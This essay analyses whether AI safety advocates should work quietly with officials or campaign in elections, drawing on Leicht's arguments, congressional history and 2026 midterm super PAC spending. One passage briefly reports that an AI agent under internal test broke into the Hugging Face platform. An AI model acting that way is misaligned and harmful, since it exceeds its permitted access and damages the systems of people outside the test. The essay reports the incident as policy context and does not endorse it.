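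The Affordable Care Act suggests that laws are harder to undo than executive orders. It passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and Republicans spent years promising to repeal it. In 2017 they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but their repeal effort failed in the Senate, 49 votes to 51. However, millions of people got insurance through that law and would have noticed losing it, while hardly anyone would notice if officials stopped reading AI companies' safety reports. A hostile administration could leave an AI safety law in place and cut the staff who enforce it.

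A party might also oppose only some safety measures. Even on guns, most voters in both parties want to keep weapons from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Republicans who rejected "AI safety" as a slogan might still support testing whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon. How reassuring this is depends on which rules one thinks are necessary. Someone satisfied with audits and incident reports could accept a party's partial opposition, but someone who thinks only a long international pause would be enough could not, because other governments would have little reason to trust an American promise that might expire at the next election.

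### Who joins a movement, and why

In September 2025 Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that organizing the public would do more harm than good. At the time, the protest group PauseAI was growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book about extinction.

Leicht doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of AI can hold a mass movement together. Organizers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those simpler grievances could take over the movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise found little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, towns protesting data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence.

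He also worries that useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable, and its members might see any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk this way, so a politician could satisfy the movement with a law that regulates AI but does nothing about catastrophic risk.

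The midterms fit this prediction well. Several winning candidates for governor promised to limit data centers, which would do little to make AI safer.

Britain's campaign to leave the European Union supports Leicht's argument less than he thinks. He cites it as a movement that succeeded with one demand but couldn't transfer its supporters to another, since the UK Independence Party did poorly after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, who had led that party, later took many of the same voters into Reform UK with a wider list of complaints. Movements can evidently change their demands, though Farage's career gives little reason to expect them to do so in response to technical evidence.

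Leicht also fears accusations of astroturfing, which means passing off an organized campaign as a spontaneous one. He thinks public anger helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the anger was genuine. If safety groups had been caught organizing the people who called in, the industry could have dismissed the calls. The fights over data centers partly test this concern. Safety campaigners encouraged them, according to the Politico investigation that Ynet summarized, but politicians of both parties still gave way to the anger. Outside money may damage a protest's credibility less when the neighbors would have been angry without it.

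A movement's worst behavior could also discredit the experts. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. Leicht thinks the public is unlikely to do so when the same donors fund both. But not having a movement could hurt the experts too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack linked to fears of AI may have been a foreseeable result of experts raising the alarm before building a coalition to channel people's anger into politics.

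### What attention does to policy

Leicht later extended his argument from movements to public attention. He argues that politicians attach a new issue to whatever they already campaign on. Sanders has long argued that unrestrained corporations threaten people, so he treats AI as another example. Support for AI rules then rises and falls with voters' feelings about prices and jobs, which nobody in AI policy controls. Leicht calls drawing more public attention to AI a bet on volatility, because it makes both very good and very bad laws more likely. He acknowledges that people who think disaster is nearly certain may want to take that bet.

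He worries about bad laws because a small error in an AI policy could reverse the policy's effect. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that an alarmed public would want restrictions on the AI products it sees, but that some of the worst scenarios involve models a company uses only internally, which thieves might steal or the company might lose control of. Strict rules for released products could encourage companies to keep their most capable models internal, where outsiders can't examine them.

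Lawmakers working quietly, without a mass movement behind them, can make the same mistake. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful AI system to be slowed or shut down. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

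Leicht is more favorable to public attention when the aim is to block something. Musicians in Nashville and people who expect AI to end the world could both oppose the moratorium, though they have no shared proposal for what Congress should do instead. If he is right, public attention helped safety advocates more in 2025, when they were trying to stop a law, than it will in 2027, when they want to pass one.

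None of this shows that attention turns a party against a cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) uses climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone, with polar bears and the future of children, and the issue still split the parties. The essay attributes the split to industries that paid to portray climate action as left-wing, remedies that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who took up every other progressive cause.

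Only the last of these was under the campaigners' control. Protecting the ozone layer was also a well-known public cause in the 1970s, when many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. It didn't divide the parties, probably because the main producer eventually accepted limits. Threatened industries may turn a party against a cause whether or not its advocates keep quiet. The essay partly concedes this when it warns that "hostile actors" will keep trying to end bipartisan agreement. It proposes recruiting supporters in both parties before those actors succeed.

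### Congress when few people are watching

In June 2021, Yglesias and Bazelon proposed in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention. Members of the party out of power expect a popular, well-known law to help the president, and their own elections depend heavily on how voters feel about the president, so they have a reason to block even a bill they like. If few voters have heard of the bill, supporting it doesn't visibly help the president. In late 2020, for instance, Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and restricted hydrofluorocarbons with little fuss, because nobody presented the package as a climate bill.

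Yglesias and Bazelon advise advocates to educate congressional staff and help interested members write bills, instead of building mass organizations to make demands. They also tell presidents to stay away, citing the political scientist Frances Lee's finding that Congress divides more sharply over proposals a president champions.

Lee's finding concerns presidents rather than public attention, and the difference matters for AI safety. Trump has already taken a loud position, and advocates can't make him withdraw it by keeping quiet. A low profile didn't protect Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah once the White House opposed it, and few voters knew enough about the bill to complain.

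Later events also count against the theory. Yglesias and Bazelon contrasted quiet bills on water systems and highways with Biden's heavily publicized infrastructure plan. The two quiet bills became law that November as parts of a large infrastructure package that Biden had promoted constantly and 19 Republican senators supported. Stid, writing on the last day of that Congress, still counts the package as an achievement of the "secret" Congress, along with a law protecting same-sex marriage. Both laws were famous, so the term as he uses it is no longer limited to laws that nobody noticed.

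The gun law of 2022 suggests a more limited version of the theory. After mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, a small group of senators from both parties negotiated in private while the public watched for a result, and 15 Republican senators voted for the bill. The shootings put pressure on the senators to act, and meeting in private let them trade concessions. Something similar may be happening with data centers. On November 9, days after an election in which data centers were a prominent issue, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote only advanced the bill, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that public attention prevents agreement.

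Yglesias and Bazelon accept that partisan campaigning can pass laws if it leads to a landslide. Democrats have just won one, but they don't hold the presidency, so they still need Republican votes on most AI bills. National Law Review expects the 60-vote rule to favor bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill. That is a good reason to want Republican sponsors, but it doesn't show that any bill will pass or that the resulting law would be strong enough.

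Quiet work in Congress has so far produced no law on catastrophic risk. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut." A safety group complained that the draft Obernolte and Trahan negotiated in June did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

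The executive branch offers better evidence for working through officials. An administration committed to leaving AI companies alone intervened in 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed senior officials. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said the Treasury got involved because worried banks had contacted it. He thinks such episodes suggest that awareness among policymakers may be enough, without a public campaign. But he admits that the resulting policy suits hacking much better than other dangers. Although early access to a model lets defenders fix their software before criminals can use the model, it wouldn't let anyone stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a model might help design.

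### Quiet work with one party

The Biden order is an awkward precedent for advocates of quiet work. Safety advocates had helped promote it among officials and experts, without a mass movement or an election campaign. Republicans still turned against it, because Biden's signature was enough for them to see it as their opponents' policy.

People who favor the quiet approach can reply that the advocates were discreet but not bipartisan. Only the president signs an executive order. If the advocates had insisted on sponsors from both parties before supporting any proposal, some Republicans would have had a stake in defending it. The political damage was also large compared with what the order achieved on catastrophic risk. The order made companies report their test results but didn't stop them from releasing a model that had done badly on the tests.

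At the time, though, many advocates believed Congress wouldn't act soon, and it didn't. Waiting for Republican sponsors might have meant getting nothing. The damage may not be permanent, either, given the later safety bills from Hawley and Obernolte. The order's fate is a reason to seek sponsors in both parties, but it is little help in deciding whether to hold a march.

### Money, and the public's say

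Voters who don't know about a bill can't punish anyone for weakening it. Bawn and colleagues expected organized groups to do best in the policy areas that voters ignore, and the AI industry is very well organized. Leading the Future had raised $125 million to oppose supporters of regulation in both parties, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, and copied the approach that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 80 percent of Americans who told Gallup they wanted safety rules with federal policy, which has mostly removed obstacles for the industry. Wide support may have very little effect on policy if politicians lose nothing by ignoring it.

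Leicht thinks the comparison with small charities fighting tobacco companies is outdated. The safety side has wealthy donors and an established presence in Washington. It can also tell companies that a moderate law now would be better for them than whatever an angry public demands later. But this threat works only if companies believe the public will get involved. They might stop believing it if every safety group refused to organize people, so groups that negotiate quietly may need others to campaign publicly. Leicht himself calls it rational for advocates to draw more public attention to the issue if companies refuse every compromise, and he urges the companies not to force them into it.

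He also responds to the objection that keeping AI policy out of public view is undemocratic. He argues that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results at the next election, so he is asking for a delay, not permanent silence. This defense is reasonable for ordinary policy but weaker for a danger that its believers consider irreversible, because voters can't correct a fatal mistake afterward. Most members of Congress also did not win office on a promise about advanced AI.

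The delay was always going to be short. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expected little legislation before the midterms, a brief opening early in the new Congress, and a return to conflict as the presidential primaries approached in late 2027. Politicians who want to campaign on a problem have a reason to leave it unsolved. He was right about the first phase, but several possible Democratic candidates issued AI proposals within days of Trump's hoax posts in September 2026, so the opening may close sooner than he expected. He also thought Trump would probably sign a bipartisan bill, since a veto would embarrass Vance. That looks less likely now that Vance has defended the posts.

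### Three separate pieces of advice

People who want to keep AI safety "out of politics" may be recommending any of three things, and someone can follow one without following the others.

| Advice | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid parties | Siding with one party, or relying on policies that only one party supports | A mass march with speakers from both parties |
| Avoid mass movements | Recruiting the general public into a campaign about AI danger | Private work with officials of a single party |
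| Avoid unrelated causes | Public positions on housing, immigration or foreign wars | Loud campaigning for an AI treaty |

The advocates who worked with Biden's officials avoided a mass movement but still depended on one party. ControlAI, the British campaign, appeals directly to the public. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the group reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through unsolicited emails, and talks openly about extinction with both, although others had advised it to stick to "current issues." By the group's own count, it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers by February 2026, and 112 had backed its campaign. Its support wasn't confined to one party, even though it talked frankly about extinction.

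The most direct experimental support for staying out of party politics comes from a 2023 study in which Floyd Zhang showed some Americans that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted the journal much less and were less likely to ask for its articles about COVID-19, while the views of Biden supporters hardly changed. A safety institute that endorsed a party could expect a similar loss of trust, although the experiment did not measure what the institute might gain in access to that party's leaders.

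Instead of a mass movement, Leicht favors groups that speak for a particular set of people on a particular problem, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People with other grievances find it harder to take over such groups, and the groups' mistakes reflect less on safety researchers. But their members may never ask for rules about catastrophic risk, so this approach gives safety advocates allies on some issues without giving them a constituency of their own.

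*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* mainly argues that AI safety advocates should avoid unrelated causes. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035, then posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing politics," such as treaties and limits on computing power, from "hobby politics," meaning everything the mission doesn't require. It says safety organizations should take no positions on other subjects and their public figures should keep their personal causes private. It would still allow them to endorse candidates based on AI safety, so it isn't an argument for staying out of elections.

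People disagree about which politics AI safety requires. One reader, in the discussion below *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, thinks AI will most likely kill everyone by first giving a few people dictatorial power. That reader therefore considers opposing concentrated power part of AI safety and thinks the movement should shift to the left. Another commenter replies that much of the left considers AI a scam, and that Republicans such as Hawley and DeSantis are open to persuasion. That is a fair reason not to join the left, but it doesn't show that concentrated power is a separate issue from AI safety.

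Data centers are just as hard to classify. They are essential to someone who wants to slow AI development by limiting computing power, but a separate cause to someone who wants audits. Even advocates who take no side have to decide what to tell a worried neighbor who is mistaken about water use. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that blunt corrections do the cause more harm than good because people hear them as contempt.

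## The argument for taking AI safety into elections

Other people who worry about AI think politicians will act only when elections force them to. They offer four arguments: governments act on issues that voters punish them over, one party's support is better than none, candidates make their real commitments in primaries, and advocates can learn to win elections only by fighting them. Each argument rests on a different claim about politics, so one can be wrong without weakening the others. They also support different kinds of campaign.

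### What voters punish

On this view, large majorities for AI rules have achieved little because hardly anyone has lost an election for opposing such rules. The argument holds even if few people have based their vote on AI so far, as long as politicians expect that many will. As Zaller conceded, leaders often act on guesses about what the public will want later.

After the midterms, some conservatives urged Republicans to expect that. Janet Kelly, who runs the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, told the party that AI had been an "undercurrent issue" behind its losses. HeadTopics' *Janet Kelly Urges GOP to Address AI Concerns Ahead of 2028* (2026) describes her group's memo, which cites Navigator Research polls showing that the share of voters who called AI an important priority for Congress and the president rose from 7 to 21 percent in about a year. Among people who told NBC's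 exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor, 65 percent voted Democratic and 33 percent Republican. The conclusion suits Kelly because she wants Republicans to take up the issue, but it was also unwelcome to her own side.

After the warnings of September 2026, Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium on state AI laws, told CNN that the country needed "substantially more regulation" of AI. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* suggests he may have found a way to distinguish himself from Vance. He may also have been frightened, since he called the warnings "scary as hell."

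Skeptics reply that the punishment is imaginary. In May 2026, Semafor's *A corruption election* called the backlash against AI a "polling artifact." Seventy percent of Americans told Gallup that they didn't want a data center nearby, but fewer than 1 percent volunteered advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The column also noted that the "tech-lash" of 2017 had little effect on national elections. Just before the midterms, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) placed the truth somewhere between the claims of the safety groups and those of the industry.

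A more serious problem is that politicians can satisfy worried voters without making AI safer. Kelly herself describes voters' fear of AI as inseparable from their economic worries, such as having a child who can't find a job after college. There is fairly good evidence that politicians fear how voters will react to AI in general, but almost none that they fear how voters will react to the risk of humans losing control of it.

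### One party or none

In September 2025, *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* (Kuperman, 2025) proposed a new party devoted to AI safety. When a reader worried that this would polarize the issue, Kuperman replied that he would rather have one party support AI safety and the other oppose it than have both ignore it.

Winning over one party makes sense if both would otherwise neglect AI safety, because a committed party can hold hearings, appoint sympathetic officials and pass state laws even when it lacks the votes to pass federal ones. But by the end of 2026 neither party was ignoring the issue, and Republicans such as Obernolte and Hawley had written safety bills. If advocates win over the whole Democratic Party, they might lose the support of these Republicans.

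Major laws sometimes come from one party, though less often than the argument implies. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee identified 254 policy priorities of congressional majorities over thirty years. According to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*, only 10 of them, or 4 percent, became clear successes without support from the minority party and its top leaders. Winning a majority therefore seldom lets a party enact what it wants on its own. The other 96 percent were not all bipartisan laws, because many of those priorities failed outright.

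#### Two laws passed without Republicans

The Affordable Care Act is the standard example of a party-line law that lasted. The Senate passed it by 60 to 39 in December 2009 and the House by 219 to 212 the following March. In its first decade, the law faced more than 70 repeal attempts in Congress and more than 2,000 legal challenges (Scheffler 2024). Many of its central parts survived, although in 2017 Republicans eliminated the tax penalty for going without insurance.

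The climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act did much worse. That law also passed without a Republican vote, in August 2022, by 51 to 50 in the Senate, with Vice President Harris breaking the tie, and by 220 to 207 in the House. In July 2025 Republicans undid much of it in the same budget bill from which senators had removed the AI moratorium. That bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House by 218 to 214. Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Adviser Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot* describes the climate provisions as "immediately scrapped," which slightly overstates the change. The bill ended tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, but it kept some support for nuclear power and batteries.

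People who benefit from a law don't always save it. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to spare some of the energy credits, partly because companies were building factories in their districts, but most of those still in office voted for the 2025 bill that cut them. The health law had been in force longer when its opponents got a chance to repeal it, and more people depended on it. An AI safety law would have few such beneficiaries, so it might have to rely on firms that earn money from audits and on AI developers that have already paid to comply and don't want a new competitor to escape the cost.

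Research on repeals is consistent with these cases. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) examined major repeals over more than 130 years and found that they spike when a united majority returns to power after a long time in the minority. An earlier analysis, LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, reports that a landmark law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls. This analysis counts a law as repealed once it loses at least one major provision, as Good Authority explains, so some "repealed" laws still have most of their original effects.

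Support from both parties doesn't guarantee that a law will last either. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness. The House approved the final bill by 328 to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11. Older people objected to the extra tax that paid for the expansion, and Congress repealed it the next year. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* presents the case as an exception to Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal.

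For AI, the greater obstacle is passing such a law at all. Democrats had 60 senators in December 2009. They passed the 2022 law with 50 by using a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority but is limited to provisions that mainly affect taxes and spending. A tax on AI chips or money for government testing might qualify, but licensing and mandatory audits almost certainly would not. Democrats would need Republican votes for those measures unless they gained enough seats or abolished the 60-vote rule.

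### Commitments made in primaries

A president can do some things without 60 Senate votes. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) advises people concerned about AI to help elect a president from either party who shares that concern. He argues that by the general election, both nominees will call for caution on AI because the public wants them to, so voters won't be able to tell who means it. The real choice will come in the primaries, which will be open in both parties in 2028. Advocates therefore have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates.

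This argument depends on candidates keeping their primary commitments once in office, and on a president being able to slow AI development through executive power. Biden's order and the Trump administration's response to Mythos show that presidents can at least intervene quickly. Herd thinks they could go much further in an emergency. He also expects much of the danger to fall in the 2029–2033 presidential term. If he is right, it matters less that a later president could reverse the policy.

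Presidents have kept some promises made in primaries and broken others. In 1988 George H. W. Bush signed a pledge against raising income taxes and used the issue against Bob Dole in the New Hampshire primary. He broke the promise in 1990, and in 1992 Patrick Buchanan attacked him for it and won 37 percent of the Republican vote in New Hampshire. Joe Biden promised shortly before the South Carolina primary in 2020 to nominate a Black woman to the Supreme Court, and did so two years later. Both promises were specific enough for anyone to see whether the president had kept them, unlike a promise to "take AI seriously."

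Likely candidates have already changed what they say about AI. In August 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) found Democratic contenders avoiding Sanders's proposal. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that within a day at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation. Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Senator Chris Murphy wanted regulation that would let research continue safely. By late October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described AI anxiety as a rallying cry for the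 party.

Politicians who change position this quickly can be persuaded, which supports Herd's advice. But they could change back just as quickly, and most have not yet suffered any consequences for what they said.

The Republican race could also include a real debate about AI. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Vance suspects the companies calling for oversight want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Cruz and DeSantis, both possible challengers, have been more critical of the industry. A dispute among Republicans would give their voters something to consider besides whether Democrats support AI safety. Herd accepts that candidates may use AI safety to attack the other party, but he thinks the risk is smaller in primaries, where they are mostly trying to beat members of their own.

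A reader commenting on Herd's post objects that AI will decide few primary votes and that party leaders may settle on a nominee before voters have much influence. This objection is harder to answer, and Herd concedes that he should have presented his argument as conditional on AI becoming a bigger issue. He points out that voters' main concerns are so scattered that only 7 percent name immigration first. If AI reached that level, he argues, candidates might change what they say and whom they hire. He also expects people who voice a concern in public to end up believing it.

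Another reader shows how hard it is to choose a candidate by sincerity. Ocasio-Cortez favors drastic restrictions on data centers but doesn't seem worried about catastrophe. Vance has read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which AI escapes human control, but dismisses most safety concerns. Advocates who want a president with the right beliefs could disagree about both candidates with advocates who want restrictive policies. Herd thinks rules meant to protect jobs might also slow dangerous AI, so Ocasio-Cortez could be good for safety without being worried about it.

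AI developers are also paying attention to the election timetable. The day after the midterms, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, published *2028*, which puts five questions to anyone considering a presidential run. If candidates do form their positions early, they will hear from the industry at the same time as from safety advocates, and the industry can offer them more.

### Learning by campaigning

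In March 2025, Richardson (2025) warned AI safety advocates in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics* against waiting until the presidential election to enter politics. He listed what ordinary campaigners know about their own side but AI safety advocates did not know about theirs: who their base is, which voters they could win over, which messages work, which issues the public trusts them on, and how their kind of campaign usually goes wrong. He doubted that anyone could find the answers by theorizing, and suggested starting with the 2026 midterms.

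In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon with a focus on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas by about two to one, and much of the local coverage was about why a billionaire cared so much about the seat. A poll would probably have found that voters liked pandemic prevention, but it might not have shown, as the campaign did, that the press would focus on his supporters' money.

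But newcomers can hire people who already have this experience. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, did very well in 2024, its first full election, with help from experienced consultants. Richardson's argument is strongest for knowledge that newcomers can't buy, such as how voters react to a candidate who talks about extinction.

Elections are also a poor way to find out what works, because so many things affect each result. Hashim and colleagues describe how, before the midterms, safety groups were already publishing analyses of AI's effect on the races, while industry groups accused them of claiming credit for wins they hadn't caused. A campaign that can't tell which of its ads changed votes may become more confident without learning much. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. After the election it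 announced another $1.1 million for research on how to talk about AI, according to Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, which suggests the campaign alone had not taught it enough. Safety groups could get both campaign experience and a proper test of what works by comparing randomly chosen groups of voters during a campaign.

### Which strategy each argument supports

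An advocate convinced by these arguments has at least four options: back champions in both parties, capture one party, run single-issue candidates, or build a mass movement that endorses nobody.

Public First backs champions in both parties. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, it was founded by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one. Herd's argument supports this strategy best, because either party could produce the next president. The argument from punishment supports it too, if the group is willing to spend against opponents of AI safety in both parties. The strategy is awkward because a sympathetic member of Congress also helps decide which party runs the chamber. Electing a Republican who favors audits could give control of the floor to a speaker who won't allow a vote on them.

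The claim that support from one party is better than support from none is an argument for capturing a party, which is roughly what Tomorrow Together is attempting. One of its founders, Rob Flaherty, says AI was a "jump ball" at the beginning of the midterm cycle and credits Trump with giving Democrats the lead. In the Navigator polling that Kelly cited, voters trusted Democrats over Trump and Republicans on AI by 32 percent to 23 percent. That lead is larger than in earlier polls, but Democrats were already ahead by similar margins on the economy and the deficit, so it isn't yet clear evidence that they own the issue. The strategy also needs a way around the Senate's 60-vote rule.

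Single-issue candidates are mainly useful for learning and for getting attention. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that Carson is likely to run as a Democrat, although he last served in Congress in 2005 and a person who knows his plans called the run a "keyhole shot." His run would test messages on a national audience. It might also damage the strategy of backing both parties, since Republicans would have a reason to see the group he co-founded as Democratic, and his Democratic rivals could point out that it had spent millions on Republicans.

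A separate AI safety party carries a greater risk because it would probably take more votes from whichever major candidate was closer to its views. A candidate who loses a primary and drops out doesn't create that problem. Kuperman argues that third parties can matter without winning. He credits Ross Perot with moving deficit reduction into the mainstream, and notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., polling at about 5 percent, traded his endorsement of Trump for control of the health department. But in 2000 Ralph Nader, the Green Party's candidate, received more than 97,000 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537, and most environmentalists would have preferred Al Gore.

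The argument for a mass movement that endorses no candidates is that politicians respond to voters. John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told Leicht that politicians will do nothing without the public, and that people believe their neighbors far more than experts. Leicht answered that he didn't mind people getting involved on their own but objected to organizations building that involvement strategically, and that if Sherman was right about the public, nobody would need to build anything. That reply seems too simple, because the American civil rights movement had both deep popular support and extensive planning by organizations. Its best-known leader, Martin Luther King Jr., generally avoided endorsing candidates. In 1964 the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act by 73 to 27, with 27 Republicans in favor.

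Even such a movement has to tell its members how politicians behave, or angry voters won't know whom to punish. One of Herd's readers suggested public ratings of parties and policies on AI safety, like those for animal welfare in France.

### A comparison in numbers

The choice between quiet work and elections depends on how likely each is to produce a law and how long the law would last. Suppose that at some point a company will be about to build an AI system it can't control, and that a safety law would prevent this if in force at the time. The probabilities below are all invented.

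On the quiet route, advocates support a bipartisan bill in 2027 and stay out of elections. The bill has a 30 percent chance of passing. If it passes, there is a 10 percent chance that Congress repeals it before the critical moment. The chance that the law is in force at that moment is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27 percent.

On the electoral route, advocates help one party campaign on AI safety in 2028 and pass a law in 2029. The party has a 60 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 75 percent chance of passing the law, so the law has a 45 percent chance of passing. If *r* is the chance that it is later repealed, the probability that the law is in force when needed is 0.45 × (1 − *r*). The electoral route is better than quiet work if *r* is below 40 percent and worse if *r* is above it.

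Waiting until 2029 has a cost, because the critical moment could come first.

| Chance that the critical moment comes before 2029 | Quiet route | Electoral route before any repeal | Repeal chance at which the routes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 45% | 40% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 25% |
| 40% | 27% | 27% | 0% |

Repeal is a minor worry on Herd's timing. A president who signed the law in 2029 could veto its repeal until 2033. If the other party has an even chance of winning each later presidential election, and repeals the law half the time when it wins, the risk of repeal is 25 percent after one election and about 44 percent after two. The 44 percent figure is above the tie even in the first row. So people who expect the danger soon after 2029 have more reason to favor elections than people who expect it in the late 2030s, and people who expect it before 2029 have little reason to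 wait for elections.

The chance of passing a law after a victory matters more than any of these factors. If it is below 45 percent instead of 75, the electoral route's chance of success falls below 27 percent, even if repeal is impossible. That is a realistic possibility with the 60-vote rule in place. The quiet route could fail because of Trump's veto, though the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* describes research finding that divided government has historically reduced the number of landmark laws by only a few each term.

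Advocates can also try for a bill in 2027 and turn to elections if it fails. At the 40 percent tie, where each route alone has a 27 percent chance of success, trying both raises the chance to about 46 percent, assuming that neither effort damages the other. A campaign that turned Republicans against the bill would reduce that advantage, and the calculation leaves out any other harm from polarization.

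The hardest decision for advocates is whether to accept a moderate bill that could pass or hold out for a better one. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the safety coalition as betting that later offers will be better. Suppose the coalition's support would make the 2027 bill certain to pass, with the same 10 percent risk of repeal. Accepting it would give a 90 percent chance of having a law when it is needed, compared with at most 45 percent from waiting for 2029. The later law would have to be at least twice as effective to justify the wait.

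## What happened when AI safety entered election campaigns

Before 2026, the best-known attempt to put someone from the AI safety community into Congress was Carrick Flynn's losing 2022 campaign in Oregon, which focused on pandemic prevention. Flynn had helped set up a research center on AI governance at Oxford. Supporters who discussed the race early on put his chances anywhere from about 5 percent to nearly even. The optimists liked his fundraising and his story of growing up poor in rural Oregon, while the pessimists pointed out that voters didn't know him and that local politicians had endorsed his main rival, Andrea Salinas.

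Sam Bankman-Fried's money made Flynn well known, but it also gave his opponents something to campaign against. After a super PAC allied with House Democratic leaders spent about $1 million more to support him, several other candidates jointly condemned the spending, and the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus put more than $1 million into supporting Salinas. Much the same thing happened in 2026, but the sums were larger and AI was the reason for the spending.

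### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which raised a very large fund, used it to punish a few opponents and gave to friendly candidates in both parties. If candidates are afraid enough of being punished, such a network doesn't have to attack most of them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, gave $25 million each, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

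Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain "global AI superiority," and the politicians who support such policies (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

Public First formed a few months later to counter it. The group wants AI companies to disclose more about their most capable models, supports limits on chip exports and opposes preemption, according to HR NEWS (2026). Scripps News reported that its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction may make little difference, because Anthropic's gift can pay for lobbying and staff while other donors pay for campaigns.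 Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs.

The industry doesn't seem to have outspent the safety side. Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Sataua gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, based on the writer Molly White's spending tracker. That total covers only House and Senate races, while the networks' own figures probably include state races and other costs. Both networks spent far less than Fairshake ($166 million) and Elon Musk (more than $445 million).

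Most of the AI money went into primaries. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, and that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future thought primaries were better for building candidates' name recognition and shaping their approach to AI, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch article. But this doesn't fully explain why the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, when it still had $34 million. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become.

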